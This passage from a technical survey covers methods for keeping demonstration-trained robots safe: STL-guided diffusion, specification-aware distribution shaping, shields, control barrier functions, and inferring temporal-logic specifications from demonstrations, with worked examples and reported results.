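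*Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) steers the noise removal towards satisfying the specification. A separate neural network predicts the states that the proposed actions would lead to, and each step shifts the actions in the direction that most increases the STL robustness of those states. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to move a can into a box and always keep it within five degrees of upright. Over 50 runs, guidance reduced violations from 84% to 4%, and the arm completed the task every time. Generating several sequences and choosing the most robust one only reduced violations to 82%. *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) also uses a smooth version of robustness to guide a diffusion policy.

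Guidance steers the policy toward satisfying the specification but does not enforce it, and two of the 50 guided runs still failed. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be above 10%. The method also looks only a short way ahead, so it suits a requirement like "always upright" better than a requirement to arrive somewhere much later.

*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) imposes the specification as a hard constraint. Its robots choose from a short list of moves, and a pretrained network gives each move a probability. At every step, the method removes the moves after which the formula can no longer hold and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The result is the distribution closest to the network's own, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that gives the removed moves zero probability. If the network gives 0.6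 to forward, 0.3 to left and 0.1 to right, and forward is ruled out, the probabilities become 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right.

The method simulates each move followed by a backup policy designed only to satisfy the formula, and deletes the move if the backup policy then fails. If the simulation matches reality and the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the start, the robot is certain to satisfy it. The "smallest change" depends on the backup policy, because the method also deletes moves from which only a better backup policy could recover.

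Yüksel and Aksaray asked simulated household robots to find a laptop while also visiting three regions within 180 steps and never entering two forbidden ones. They ran each combination of network and backup policy 200 times. The original networks, which had no information about the formula, never satisfied it, and the constrained ones always did. The table shows how often the robots still found the laptop.

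| Network | Training | No constraint | First backup policy | Second backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | Imitation | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | Reinforcement learning | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The network trained only by imitation lost the most. The constraint sends the robot to places that its demonstrators had no reason to visit, where cloned policies are least reliable. Staying as close as possible to the demonstrator's choice at each step therefore does not ensure that the robot completes the demonstrator's task. FLaRe, which started from SPOC and was trained further with reinforcement learning, lost at most 4.5 percentage points.

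## Blocking unsafe actions while the agent acts

Yüksel and Aksaray left their pretrained networks unchanged and checked each move before the robot made it. Some researchers would enforce every hard requirement this way, with a separate component that can overrule the policy. Even if all its training examples were safe, a neural network may pass every test and still fail in an untested state. The separate component needs only the invariant and a model of the parts of the world that affect that invariant, so engineers may be able to verify the component even when they can't verify the policy. It also protects the robot early in training, when the policy is worst. Demonstrations then affect only how well the robot does its task, so they can be few, clumsy or even unsafe.

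In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on 50 demonstrations per task to sort blocks beside a person, take blocks from a moving hand and bring food to a mouth. Without a filter, the cloned policies completed 79% of their runs and broke the safety limits in every run. With a filter that could slow or stop the arm, they completed 80% and never broke the limits. Moving too fast while contact was possible counted as a violation, so the unfiltered arm didn't necessarily hit anyone.

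### Computing a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought this idea to learning agents by adapting earlier work on enforcing safety properties in running systems. They compute a shield in four steps:

1. Turn the formula into a safety automaton, a small machine that follows the run and enters an error state as soon as the run violates the formula. "Never hit a rock" needs one ordinary state. "Never stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps", a rule from one of their grids, needs a few more to count the steps.
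2. Combine the automaton with a model of the environment. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment might do.
3. Find the set W of states from which the agent can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does.
4. In each state of W, allow only the actions whose every possible outcome is also in W.

The third step starts with W₀, the set of all states that satisfy the invariant now, and repeatedly removes states with no safe action:

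Wₖ₊₁ = {g in Wₖ : some action a has Post(g, a) ⊆ Wₖ}.

Post(g, a) is the set of states that could follow if the agent takes action a in state g. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set is W.

Suppose a current carries a boat across a grid. At each step, the boat must move one cell right, up or down. Hitting a rock or leaving the grid violates the invariant. A dock in the top right corner holds the boat once it arrives.

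| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | free | free | free | free | dock |
| Row 1 | free | free | rock | rock | free |
| Row 0 | free | free | free, but a trap | free, but a trap | rock |

The cell to the right of (1, 0) has no rock, so checking only the next step would let the boat move there. From (2, 0) it can only continue to (3, 0), where every move ends in a violation, so checking two steps ahead would also allow the move. The algorithm removes (3, 0) in its first pass, (2, 0) in its second, and nothing in its third. The shield therefore blocks "right" at (1, 0) and leaves only "up".

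Enforcing safety isn't enough to get the boat to the dock, just as it wasn't enough to keep the cart's pole balanced. The shield would let the boat move up and down the first column forever.

In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a 100-litre water tank can take in up to two litres per second, and its valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Their shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow could add six litres and the level must stay below 100. This limit comes from the search over the 602 combined states and is not stated in the specification.

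A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions, or it can replace the policy's choice when that choice is unsafe. Replacing choices also works for a policy that has finished training, such as one cloned from demonstrations. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the formula holds as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could make it lead to a violation. Computing the shields took 2 seconds for a 9 × 9 grid with bombs and 0.6 seconds for a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent. In a simulated driving task, the shielded learner never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

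### Barrier functions

A car or robot arm has infinitely many states, so an algorithm can't remove them one by one. Control engineers instead use a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere. Every action must satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, so a run that starts safe stays safe. At each moment, a filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the policy's choice that meets this condition.

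Suppose a robot that can change its speed instantly drives towards a wall, h is its distance from the wall in metres, and α is 0.5 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is four metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is one metre away. If the policy outputs a speed of 3 metres per second at four metres, the filter reduces it to 2.

Traps like the boat's also exist here. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it is heading for a wall 1 metre away, its distance to the wall is still positive, but no action can prevent a collision. A valid h must therefore account for speed, and such functions are hard to design by hand for complicated machines.

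*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) learns h from an expert's safe runs. It makes h clearly positive at the recorded states and limits how fast h can change between them. If h is 0.2 at a recorded state and can change by at most 1 per metre, it stays positive within 0.2 metres of that state. The safety proof requires known, smooth dynamics. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) allows bounded errors in the model and the sensors, and tests its method on simulated driving from camera images. Its guarantee depends on how densely the demonstrations cover the safe region. In both methods the demonstrations help define what is safe, so unsafe recordings would now be harmful.

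Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, build the barrier function into the imitation itself. In adversarial imitation, one network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner tries to become indistinguishable from the expert. Vishwakarma and colleagues require the discriminator to score each move from s to s′ as

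q(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)),

which is positive when the move satisfies the barrier condition in discrete time. They treat the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe. The recordings contain only positions, without actions or safety labels.

Vishwakarma and colleagues trained small vehicles in simulation, then ran each version 20 times on hardware with obstacles in new places. Without the barrier condition, a learned policy collided in 10 runs and a planner collided in 6, and neither reached the goal in any run. With the condition, neither collided, but the planner reached the goal 13 times and the policy only once, so the policy's lack of collisions is less impressive than it looks. The method also doesn't block unsafe actions, because the barrier function h only shapes the reward or the planner's costs. The researchers acknowledge that the method can become too cautious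 when the expert shows only a few of the valid strategies. This happens because the method treats everything else as unsafe.

### Deadlines and moving targets

A shield can also enforce an appointment. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, require a simulated robot to visit moving chargers and targets on time while it learns another task from a reward. They used no demonstrations. The robot knows each target's present position and top speed but not its route. For a single target, the barrier function is the spare time,

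b = time left − (worst-case distance) / (robot's top speed − largest disturbance).

Suppose a robot must reach a charger within 40 seconds. The charger is 20 metres away and can move away at 0.5 metres per second, so the worst-case distance is 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 metres. If the robot's top speed is 2 metres per second and disturbances can slow it by 0.5 metres per second, the trip takes at most 26.7 seconds, leaving 13.3 seconds to spare. With several targets, the method puts them in a feasible order, adds the worst-case distances between them, and uses the smallest spare time. The filter lets the robot explore freely while b is large and steers it towards the target as b approaches zero.

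In the first test, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 time steps:

G_[0,210] F_[0,90] (charger₁ ∨ charger₂).

In the first test, the agent satisfied the requirement in 99.56% of cases during training. In the second test, it had to reach two randomly moving targets in set time windows, stay at each for 10 steps, and visit a charger every 110 steps. It succeeded in 95.2% of cases. In both tests, it earned less reward than an unconstrained learner because it spent time away from the rewarded area.

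Yüksel and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to late arrivals. When the robot can't move fast enough to meet the barrier condition, the filter relaxes the condition by an amount ε, at a heavy penalty. They prove that the delay is at most ε/γ, where γ plays the role of α. But the filter sets ε during the run, so a designer doesn't know the maximum delay in advance. A small delay may be acceptable for charging but not for a requirement such as leaving a crossing before a train arrives. The method also assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction.

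### Staying in the right phase of a task

Some invariants apply only during one phase of a task. For example, a robot serving soup moves its spoon to the pot, scoops, and carries the soup to a bowl, and it must keep the spoon level while carrying the soup. *Temporal Logic Imitation* (Wang, Figueroa and colleagues, 2022) turns an LTL formula into an automaton that uses sensor readings to choose the next phase. If someone knocks the spoon and the soup spills, the automaton sends the robot back to scoop again. However, the imitated motion can spill the soup at the same point every time, and the robot then repeats the cycle forever.

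The motion in each phase must therefore stay inside the phase (invariance) and eventually reach the next one (reachability). Wang and colleagues obtain reachability by learning the motion as a dynamical system, a rule that assigns a velocity to every position, constrained so that every path leads to a target point on the border of the next phase. To obtain invariance, the algorithm places a flat boundary through the last position inside the phase whenever the sensors detect an unplanned exit. As the robot nears this boundary, the controller shrinks the part of the velocity that would cross it, reaching zero at the boundary, so the robot slides along it instead. The table gives success rates for a single phase as noise in the starting position increases.

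| Motion policy | No noise | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned neural network | 88.9% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| Cloned neural network with boundaries | 91.9% | 83.6% | 76.0% |
| Dynamical system | 100% | 97.0% | 86.9% |
| Dynamical system with boundaries | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The boundaries kept both kinds of motion inside the phase, but the neural network sometimes got stuck there. In 30 trials on a real arm, six people disturbed the soup task, and the robot eventually succeeded in every trial. Each experiment used at most three demonstrations. The proof assumes perfect sensors, convex phases and a finite number of disturbances. A more important limitation for safety is that the robot finds each boundary by crossing it. Wang and colleagues can accept this because a crossing only spills some soup, but the procedure is unsuitable for hazards such as cliffs, where the robot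 can't afford to cross even once.

### Objections and replies

Building a shield requires knowing in advance which actions are dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable, though a rough model is often enough. If the environment does something the model excludes, their guarantee no longer holds. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) points out that demonstrations rarely contain the dynamics that most control-based filters require. It proposes a filter for camera-based policies that instead looks for regions from which the policy achieves its best possible success rate. This differs from enforcing an invariant specified by a designer.

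Other shields rely on a model learned from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that an algorithm continually updates from new data. It reports a trade-off, because the agent may have to explore beyond the allowed actions to collect that data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) requires each new safe set to pass a certification test. Its shield works only inside that set, and outside it the run ends or restarts, which may be impossible for a physical robot. An agent with no prior knowledge discovers unsafe states only by entering them. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning*, Ji and Filieri (2023) train such an agent in small simulations built from its past violations, which reduced further violations by 40.3% on average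 compared with standard methods.

Shields can also be too cautious. In the river example, suppose a move to the right occasionally carries the boat two cells. The shield must then also block "right" at (0, 0) and (0, 1), even if this happens only once in a thousand moves. It is still the least restrictive shield for that model, but the model doesn't include how likely each outcome is. A probabilistic shield can allow small risks, but they add up. A 0.1% risk at each of 100 steps gives a total risk of about 9.5%. The risk estimates may also be wrong. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) tested a shield that handed control of a simulated hopping robot to a backup policy whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 99%. The robot succeeded 6.4% more often but still fell short of 99%, probably because it visited states unlike those in the training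 data.

Corrections can also push an imitating robot into states that no demonstration covered, as happened with Yüksel and Aksaray's household robots. In the block-sorting task, Römer and colleagues compared a barrier function, which steered the arm away from the person, with their own filter, which only slows or stops the arm along the path the policy chose. The arm completed 43% of its runs with the barrier function and 80% with the filter. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the average completion rate was 4% with the barrier function and about 70% with braking, which was roughly the rate with no intervention. Braking does little harm because the policy's inputs are camera images and joint angles, not speed, so slowing the arm doesn't make them unfamiliar. Braking suits obstacles that move away, but if someone leaves a box in the path, the arm may wait indefinitely. Römer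 and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

A policy that trains with a shield may come to depend on it. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the learner can either penalise the original action or credit that action with the replacement's reward. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases, and *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) also notes that the safety guarantee doesn't cover the policy without its filter. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured the effect with three simulated robots crossing among four obstacles. A standard learner that had trained with a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes once they removed the filter. The learner had overvalued unsafe actions because the filter replaced them with safe ones, and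 its training data contained almost no near-collisions that could have corrected this.

The simplest option is to leave the filter on. This takes little computation for one robot, but a joint filter for a team needs every robot's position and intended action. With 20 robots, the filter's calculation took 16.9 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, not counting the time to collect the data. Gadipudi and colleagues instead train the policy to imitate the filter near collisions, so that the policy can run without the filter.

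## Inferring the specification from the demonstrations

Graded rewards, constraints and shields all depend on a correctly written formula. Many people who can show a robot a task could not write that formula. If the formula were wrong, LfD-STL would grade every demonstration by the wrong standard, and a shield would enforce the wrong rule at every step. Some researchers therefore infer the formula from the demonstrations. This is harder than inferring only the priorities among formulas the designer already has, as PeGLearn does.

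An inferred formula also has advantages over an inferred reward, because people can read it, join it to other formulas with "and", and reuse it when the map changes. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a robot that has to recharge without touching lava. Maximum entropy IRL produced a reward under which the robot did this on the original map. Removing one charging tile made the best route under the same reward go through the lava, whereas the formula "recharge and never touch lava" means the same thing on both maps.

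### Errors in written specifications

Even a short formula can miss what its author meant. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a robot that must deliver each object before it picks up another. A user might write

G (pickup ⇒ F deliver),

which means that a delivery follows every pickup. But a robot that picks up two objects and then makes a single delivery also satisfies this formula. The correct version is

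G (pickup ⇒ X (¬pickup U deliver)),

which few non-specialists would think of.

Specialists make such mistakes too. For example, every run satisfies Puranic's time limit. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a cocktail-making robot that must never pour liquor o₂ before o₀ and o₁. The published formula, G (o₂ ⇒ X (¬o₀ ∧ ¬o₁)), only forbids pouring o₀ or o₁ in the step right after o₂. A robot could satisfy it by pouring o₂ first, pausing for one step and then pouring the others.

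### Why many formulas fit the same runs

Suppose five recordings show a robot that recharges, avoids lava and, whenever it has been in water, dries off before recharging. All five satisfy "never touch lava". They also satisfy "never touch lava before recharging", "never enter the north-east corner" (if the robot never went there), and the formula "true", which every run satisfies. Recordings of failures would rule out "true", because the correct formula must be false for them. Careful demonstrators don't provide examples of failure, so a learner that prefers short formulas will choose "true".

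At the opposite extreme, a formula that accepts only the five recorded runs also fits them perfectly but is useless on a new map. The learner needs a further assumption to choose a formula between these extremes, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume about the demonstrator.

### Comparing the demonstrator with random actions

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is trying to satisfy some formula and succeeds at least as often as chance would. Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a candidate formula, and let q be the probability that uniformly random actions would satisfy it. They use the maximum entropy principle to build a model of the demonstrator from p. Under this model, a candidate's log-probability is approximately a constant plus the number of demonstrations times

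p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

They rule out any candidate for which p is below q. The table shows the score for some invented cases.

| Candidate formula | p | q | Score per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A rule that random actions satisfy half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| A rule that random actions rarely satisfy | 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| The same rule, when one demonstration in five breaks it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.36 |
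| "Never enter the remote hole" | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The trivial formula "true" scores zero because any behavior satisfies it. The method also tolerates mistakes, since a demanding rule that one demonstrator in five breaks still scores higher than an easy rule that everyone follows. The last row shows a weakness for safety requirements. A random agent would seldom reach the remote hole, so avoiding it is weak evidence of intent, however deadly the hole is. Ten careful demonstrations would make the rule of avoiding that hole only about 1.2 times as probable as "true".

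If the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas and one formula is stricter, the stricter one scores at least as high, because random actions satisfy it no more often. The search algorithm uses this to save time, since q takes much longer to compute than p. It starts from "false", moves towards weaker formulas, and computes q only when more demonstrations satisfy a formula than satisfy any of its stricter neighbours. However, because the score favours stricter formulas, the designer has to exclude candidates that merely describe the recordings.

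Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on five demonstrations of the recharging task, with 930 candidate formulas. The algorithm took about 95 seconds and computed q for 172 candidates. It returned the intended rule: if the robot recharges after having been in water, it must have visited a drying tile since it last touched water. The robot already had the rules about reaching a charger and avoiding lava, and every candidate included them. The experiment therefore shows that the method can infer a rule that depends on history, but not that it can discover the lava rule.

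### Learning from a failed attempt

This model scores each run by its outcome, which can be misleading when actions go wrong by chance. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* instead evaluates the agent's choices. In its example, an agent heads for a yellow tile, but wind blows it off course. The agent never completes the task, but a human observer can still tell what it was trying to do.

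The method gives each run a final reward of θ if the run satisfies the candidate formula and 0 otherwise. It then computes the maximum causal entropy policy for that reward and adjusts θ until the policy satisfies the formula as often as the demonstrator did. A higher θ indicates a more competent demonstrator.

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, one of which reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.1. With θ = 5, the policy picks the better action with probability e⁴ / (e⁴ + e^0.5), or about 0.97, compared with 0.5 for a random agent. If the agent picks the better action but then slips and misses the goal, its choice is still about 1.9 times as likely under "reach the goal" as under random behaviour. Under the earlier model, the failed run would count against that formula by a factor of about 0.4.

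Computing time is a problem because a formula can depend on the whole history, so the algorithm has to account for every sequence of actions and outcomes. Four actions with two outcomes each, over ten steps, give more than a billion sequences. The paper uses binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store true-or-false functions, to merge histories that have the same consequences and skip choices that can't affect the result. The size of the diagram grows only linearly with the number of steps. The method still requires known transition probabilities.

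### Building the formula from templates

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) restricts the search to formulas with three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the robot must eventually complete, and orderings between subtasks. The user lists the possible conditions and subtasks, and the algorithm infers which belong in the formula.

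Inference starts from a prior probability for each formula. Each "always" or "eventually" clause is included independently with probability 0.8. The user chooses a prior over orderings to suit the task, such as a single fixed sequence, several separate sequences, or a branching structure in which one subtask must precede several others.

The algorithm then combines the prior with a likelihood, which measures how well each formula explains the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues first tried giving the same likelihood to every formula that a demonstration satisfies, but this tended to favor simple, uninformative formulas. Their preferred version doubles the likelihood of each satisfying demonstration for every extra clause in the formula. If ten demonstrations satisfy both a one-clause formula and a three-clause formula, the likelihood is 2²⁰, or about a million, times larger for the longer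 one. One demonstration that violates a formula is penalized enough to cancel the support of four that satisfy it.

In a simulated task, an agent had to visit five places, three of them in a fixed order, while avoiding threats. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was always among the five most probable. Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true formulas, both in simulation and for setting a dinner table. Similarity is the number of clauses that the two formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. Since each clause counts equally, a formula that lacks a safety clause could still score 90%. Inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

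The method assumes that every demonstration is acceptable, and it tends to add restrictions. If "never cross the carpet" is on the user's list and no demonstrator happened to cross the carpet, the likelihood favours including that rule. Shah and colleagues say that extra orderings make the task more restrictive but don't lead to incorrect behaviour. Adding an unnecessary prohibition is also usually safer than missing a necessary one, but it becomes a serious problem if the only way to the goal in a new building is across a carpet.

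### Evidence from routes the demonstrator did not take

A demonstrator who takes a detour probably has a reason. In the earlier grid, the straight path from (0, 0) to (4, 0) takes four moves, and the close detour around (2, 0) takes six. Suppose a demonstrator who wants to save moves takes the detour. The straight path is the only shorter one, so something on it must be forbidden. Every cell on it except (2, 0) is also on the detour, which the demonstrator considered safe. If the rule forbids particular cells, we can infer from this one safe run that (2, 0) is one of them.

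*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) applies this reasoning to continuous movement. On an optimal path, no small change can lower the cost without breaking a constraint. The equations that express this, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, help the learner locate the boundaries of the relevant regions. The algorithm finds the formula's logical structure by searching for runs that satisfy a candidate formula but have a lower cost than the demonstrations. Such a run suggests that the candidate omits a requirement the demonstrator was following.

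This addresses the problem of the path that bends around an empty patch of floor, provided that the learner knows roughly what the demonstrator was trying to minimise. Suppose the demonstrator takes the wide detour of eight moves because they like plenty of clearance. A learner that assumes they wanted to save moves can explain why they rejected the close detour only by forbidding at least one harmless cell. Chou and colleagues allow demonstrations to be somewhat suboptimal, but the more suboptimality the learner tolerates, the less it can infer from a detour.

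*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier et al., 2022) uses similar evidence to infer hard and soft constraints together. Its method, MESC-IRL, starts from a known reward for the task and uses maximum entropy IRL to learn penalties on states, actions and features that explain why the demonstrator behaved differently from what that reward predicts. A large penalty represents a hard constraint and a small one represents a preference. For example, a driver who always avoids the pavement but sometimes exceeds the speed limit would produce a large penalty for driving on the pavement and a small one for speeding. The size of a penalty shows how consistently demonstrators avoided something, but they may have avoided it every time because it was inconvenient, so a designer still has to decide whether it should be negotiable.

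### Learning an automaton around a given safety rule

Watanabe and colleagues combine inference with a written rule. The designer writes the safety requirement, and the algorithm learns the rest of the task from demonstrations. Each demonstration is a sequence of events, such as "water" or "charge", so the recordings can come from a different robot or map. Learning has three steps:

1. The algorithm arranges the demonstrations in a tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as they agree. It records how many runs follow each branch.
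2. It merges pairs of states whose continuations look alike, together with the branches below them. A parameter α controls how readily it merges.
3. It turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a probabilistic automaton, which gives each sequence of events a probability and rejects those with probability zero.

Watanabe and colleagues assume that people demonstrate their preferred behaviour more often, so they treat a more probable sequence as a more preferred one.

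Merging states lets the automaton generalise, but can also make it accept unsafe behaviour. Suppose one robot goes straight to the charger, and another enters water, dries off on the carpet and then charges. If the algorithm merges the state after "water" with the starting state, the automaton will accept "water, charge", a sequence no one demonstrated, in which the robot charges while wet.

One remedy is to learn the automaton first and then remove every unsafe transition. This always works, but the algorithm must then rescale the remaining probabilities, which distorts the learned preferences. The alternative is to prevent unsafe merges. The algorithm builds a safety automaton, as for a shield, labels each state in the tree with the matching safety state, such as "wet" or "dry", and merges two states only if their labels match. Watanabe and colleagues prove that an automaton learned this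 way never accepts a run that violates the formula, provided that no demonstration violates it.

The formula mainly prevents events that appear in the demonstrations from occurring in a dangerous order. Merging cannot introduce an event that no demonstration contains, so if no demonstrator touches lava, the automaton rejects touching lava even without a rule against it. For the same reason, it also rejects every harmless event missing from the demonstrations.

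Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on the five recharging demonstrations from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. With α = 0.4 and no safety formula, the algorithm learned in under 0.01 seconds that the robot must reach a charger and must visit the carpet after getting wet. It also concluded that the robot must reach the charger one step after leaving the carpet, because this was true of every demonstration that used the carpet. With α = 4, it merged too much and kept only the requirement to reach a charger. Adding the safety formula restored the drying rule:

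| Method with α = 4 | Automaton | Average error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unsafe transitions afterwards | 13 states, 36 transitions | 0.00165 |
| Refuse unsafe merges | much smaller | 0.00007 |

Refusing merges remained more accurate and produced smaller automata as the number of demonstrations increased, although learning took longer. None of the resulting automata violated the safety formula.

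### Trading preference against cost

After learning the automaton, the algorithm plans the robot's actions as a turn-based game against its surroundings, assuming that they will make the moves that are worst for the robot. A strategy must complete the task whatever the surroundings do. Among the strategies that meet this requirement, the algorithm compares the worst-case robot cost, such as energy, with the worst-case preference cost, −log P, where P is the probability of the resulting sequence. A low preference cost means that the robot behaves much as the demonstrators did.

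Usually no single strategy minimizes both costs, so the algorithm computes the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs that no other strategy improves on. It works backwards from the completed task. On the robot's turn, it keeps the best trade-offs available from any move. On the other player's turn, it keeps only the trade-offs the robot can guarantee whatever the reply. Suppose one reply leads to costs of (5, 5), and another leaves the robot a choice between (1, 10) and (10, 1). Before the reply, the robot can guarantee costs no worse than (5, 10) or no worse than (10, 5). The user then picks a trade-off from the front.

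| Task | Strategy | Worst robot cost | Worst preference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a moving shoal of fish and a shipwreck | Cheaper | 40 | 40.72 |
| | Preferred | 59 | 20.01 |
| Reach a charger while avoiding a pedestrian | Cheaper | 12 | 15.39 |
| | Preferred | 47 | 5.24 |
| Make a cocktail beside a person who borrows bottles | Cheaper | 4.41 | 12.65 |
| | Preferred | 4.68 | 10.88 |

In the charger task, the preferred strategy uses nearly four times as much energy. In 1,000 simulated runs of the fish task with random opponents, the robot always finished within its guaranteed costs. A real robot arm learned to build an arch from nine demonstrations, including one that took three times as many actions as the fastest. The arm used the fastest method, and planning took 0.036 seconds.

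Planning against a moving opponent takes much longer. The fish task needed about 20 minutes, and a task with two moving opponents needed about 33. The guarantees also depend on the rules of the game. In the cocktail task, the person could not take the same bottle twice and had to return each bottle within two robot steps.

The preference measure P tends to be lower for long runs, even when demonstrators would approve of them, because each extra event multiplies P by a number that is at most 1. If an uneventful step has probability 0.8, waiting ten extra steps reduces P by about 89%. A robot that waits for a pedestrian may therefore score worse than one that squeezes past, unless the safety formula forbids squeezing past.

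### Errors in the recordings

A faulty sensor may misrecord a correct demonstration. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) replaces each recording with a group of all recordings that differ from it in at most k true-or-false readings. The learner looks for the shortest formula that fits at least one member of each group, though the formula may fail on a limited share of the groups. The groups grow quickly with k. For a run of ten steps with three readings per step, a group has 31 members when k = 1 and nearly 32,000 when k = 4.

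Fahim and colleagues tested the method with both good and bad examples, which gave the learner evidence that careful demonstrations alone wouldn't provide. It still did not recover the exact formula in any of the ten tests. In four of them, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning comes on in the next step. Three times, the learner returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the relationship and omits the heat. The researchers argue that their formulas are still closer to the true ones than those of an existing method, which usually left out the timing.

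The most worrying result for safety is on the simplest invariant, where the true formula was G ¬x₀, meaning that x₀ must never happen. The method returned ¬x₀, which only requires that x₀ not hold at the first step. For a robot, this would turn "never enter the hole" into "don't start in the hole". The "always" is likely missing because the learner is biased toward short formulas and could ignore between 14% and 25% of the examples, a tolerance that suits soft goals better than prohibitions. The existing method returned G x₀, which requires the forbidden condition to hold at all times.

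### Asking about runs that nobody has recorded

The learner can also ask the user questions. In Roy and Huang's method, it keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the user's answers so far. It picks its current best guess and another formula, constructs a run on which the two disagree, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas. For the delivery robot, the learner asked about the run "pickup, pickup, deliver". The user rejected it, which ruled out a weaker formula and made the correct one the new guess.

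Such questions supply the examples of violations that careful demonstrators leave out, without anyone having to commit a violation with a real robot, such as driving it into a hole. The user also doesn't need to read or write logic.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas with a simulated user who always labelled runs correctly. When the learner compared its guess with every other remaining candidate formula, it found a formula equivalent to the true one in all 180 trials. It started with ten labelled runs and needed 6.2 further questions on average when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 when it could ask only about runs that were possible in a given environment. The largest searches generated about five million formulas.

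The learner was much less reliable when it stopped after comparing its guess with only three rival formulas and finding no question to ask. Across four ways of ordering the rivals, 135 of 320 runs in the environments ended with a wrong formula. Sixty random test runs caught only 3 of these errors, and 300 caught 21. The remaining wrong formulas disagreed with the true one on at most 0.2% of random runs. Those runs may include the situations a safety rule is meant to cover, so it matters that the learner chooses its questions deliberately.

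The user can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. When the learner used hints only to choose which competing specifications to compare first, wrong hints did no lasting harm. When it used them to narrow the search, wrong hints reduced the success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74%, depending on the setting.

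The tests did not include human users or mistaken labels. One wrong label could permanently eliminate the correct formula, because the learner discards every formula that conflicts with a label. The learner also needed the formula's approximate size. Increasing the size limit from eight symbols to nine raised the time for one search from about 9 seconds to 70 and the memory use to about 3.4 gigabytes.

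### When demonstrators share a bad habit

The main objection to inferring a safety rule from behaviour is that the rule is only as reliable as the behaviour. If every driver rolls slowly through a stop sign, "always stop" fits none of the recordings, and a method that favours strict formulas might infer that cars must not stop there. Probability models can account for occasional, independent mistakes, but they cannot detect a mistake that everyone makes.

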